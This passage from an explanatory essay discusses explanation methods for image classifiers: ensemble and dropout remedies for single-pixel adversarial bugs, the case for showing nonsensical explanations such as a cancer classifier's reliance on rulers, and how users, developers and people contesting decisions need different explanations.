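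Still, an ensemble should weaken any pattern that affects only one of its members, including the blind spots that Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. If a yellow pixel fools one network in five, the others would often outvote it. Dropout protects less when the network is in use, since it leaves a given pixel in place 80% of the time. Any larger benefit would have to come from training, because a network can't learn to depend on one pixel that is often missing.

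Better accuracy on damaged pictures is a good reason to use these remedies, regardless of their effect on explanations. The volunteers never saw the new subsets, so it is still unknown whether the remedies help people understand a network.

### The case for reporting nonsense

Carter and colleagues accept that it seems odd to use an explanation method whose results nobody can interpret, but they argue that a network may rely entirely on patterns that mean nothing to people. A faithful method would then have to show those patterns, and one that favours sensible-looking results could mislead users into thinking the network works as intended. They mention a skin cancer classifier that did well on test pictures but relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when doctors already suspected cancer. A method biased towards highlighting the skin would have hidden the problem.

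The ruler example also shows that some constraints hide more than others. A smooth mask can highlight a ruler as easily as skin, so it could have revealed this fault, as could a bundle or a concept. A smooth mask would miss only faults that are too small or too scattered for its shape. A method that pulls explanations towards the regions people consider important would be much more dangerous here, because it would tend to hide the network's reliance on the ruler, which the doctors needed to see.

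The argument depends on the network relying on the nonsense, and a sufficient subset is weak evidence that it does. Chefer and colleagues found such subsets for labels chosen at random, and Wagner and colleagues' unrestricted search produced evidence for classes that weren't in the picture. In these cases, much of the nonsense came from the search. Removing it hides the fact that someone could fool the network this way, but it doesn't hide a fault in how the network handles ordinary pictures.

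The case for reporting a nonsensical explanation is stronger for a single decisive pixel than for a scattered subset of pixels. Anyone who can run the network can check that the answer depends on the decisive pixel, so the dependence can't be an artifact of the search. For a scattered subset, a researcher can look for supporting evidence before blaming the network, for example by checking whether removing those pixels from the whole picture affects the answer.

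### Predicting a network, finding its faults or contesting its answer

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting explanations for different purposes. Someone who works with a classifier every day wants to know what it will do next. Rare pixels and odd combinations of dots are of little use for that, so it makes sense to leave them out and show recurring concepts. CRAFT's result for huskies is the best evidence that this can work, and its result for foxes is a reason to test the explanations with people on each new task.

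A developer looking for faults, by contrast, needs to see the rare and senseless cases, because ordinary testing misses them and a tidy explanation is most likely to leave them out. The developer also has time to study raw results and can run further experiments on anything suspicious. For the developer, a concept such as "dirt" helpfully summarizes a common mistake, but it can't replace a search for decisive pixels. The developer is also the only one of these readers who can retrain the network.

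Retraining doesn't help someone who wants to contest a decision the old network has already made, because explanations of the new network describe a different system. Suppose a website has rejected the dog photograph because its classifier labelled it a ship. The owner needs to show that the label was unreasonable, and "changing one pixel turns it back into a dog" shows this very well. A smooth mask over the dog's body would be easier to read but would give the owner a weaker case.
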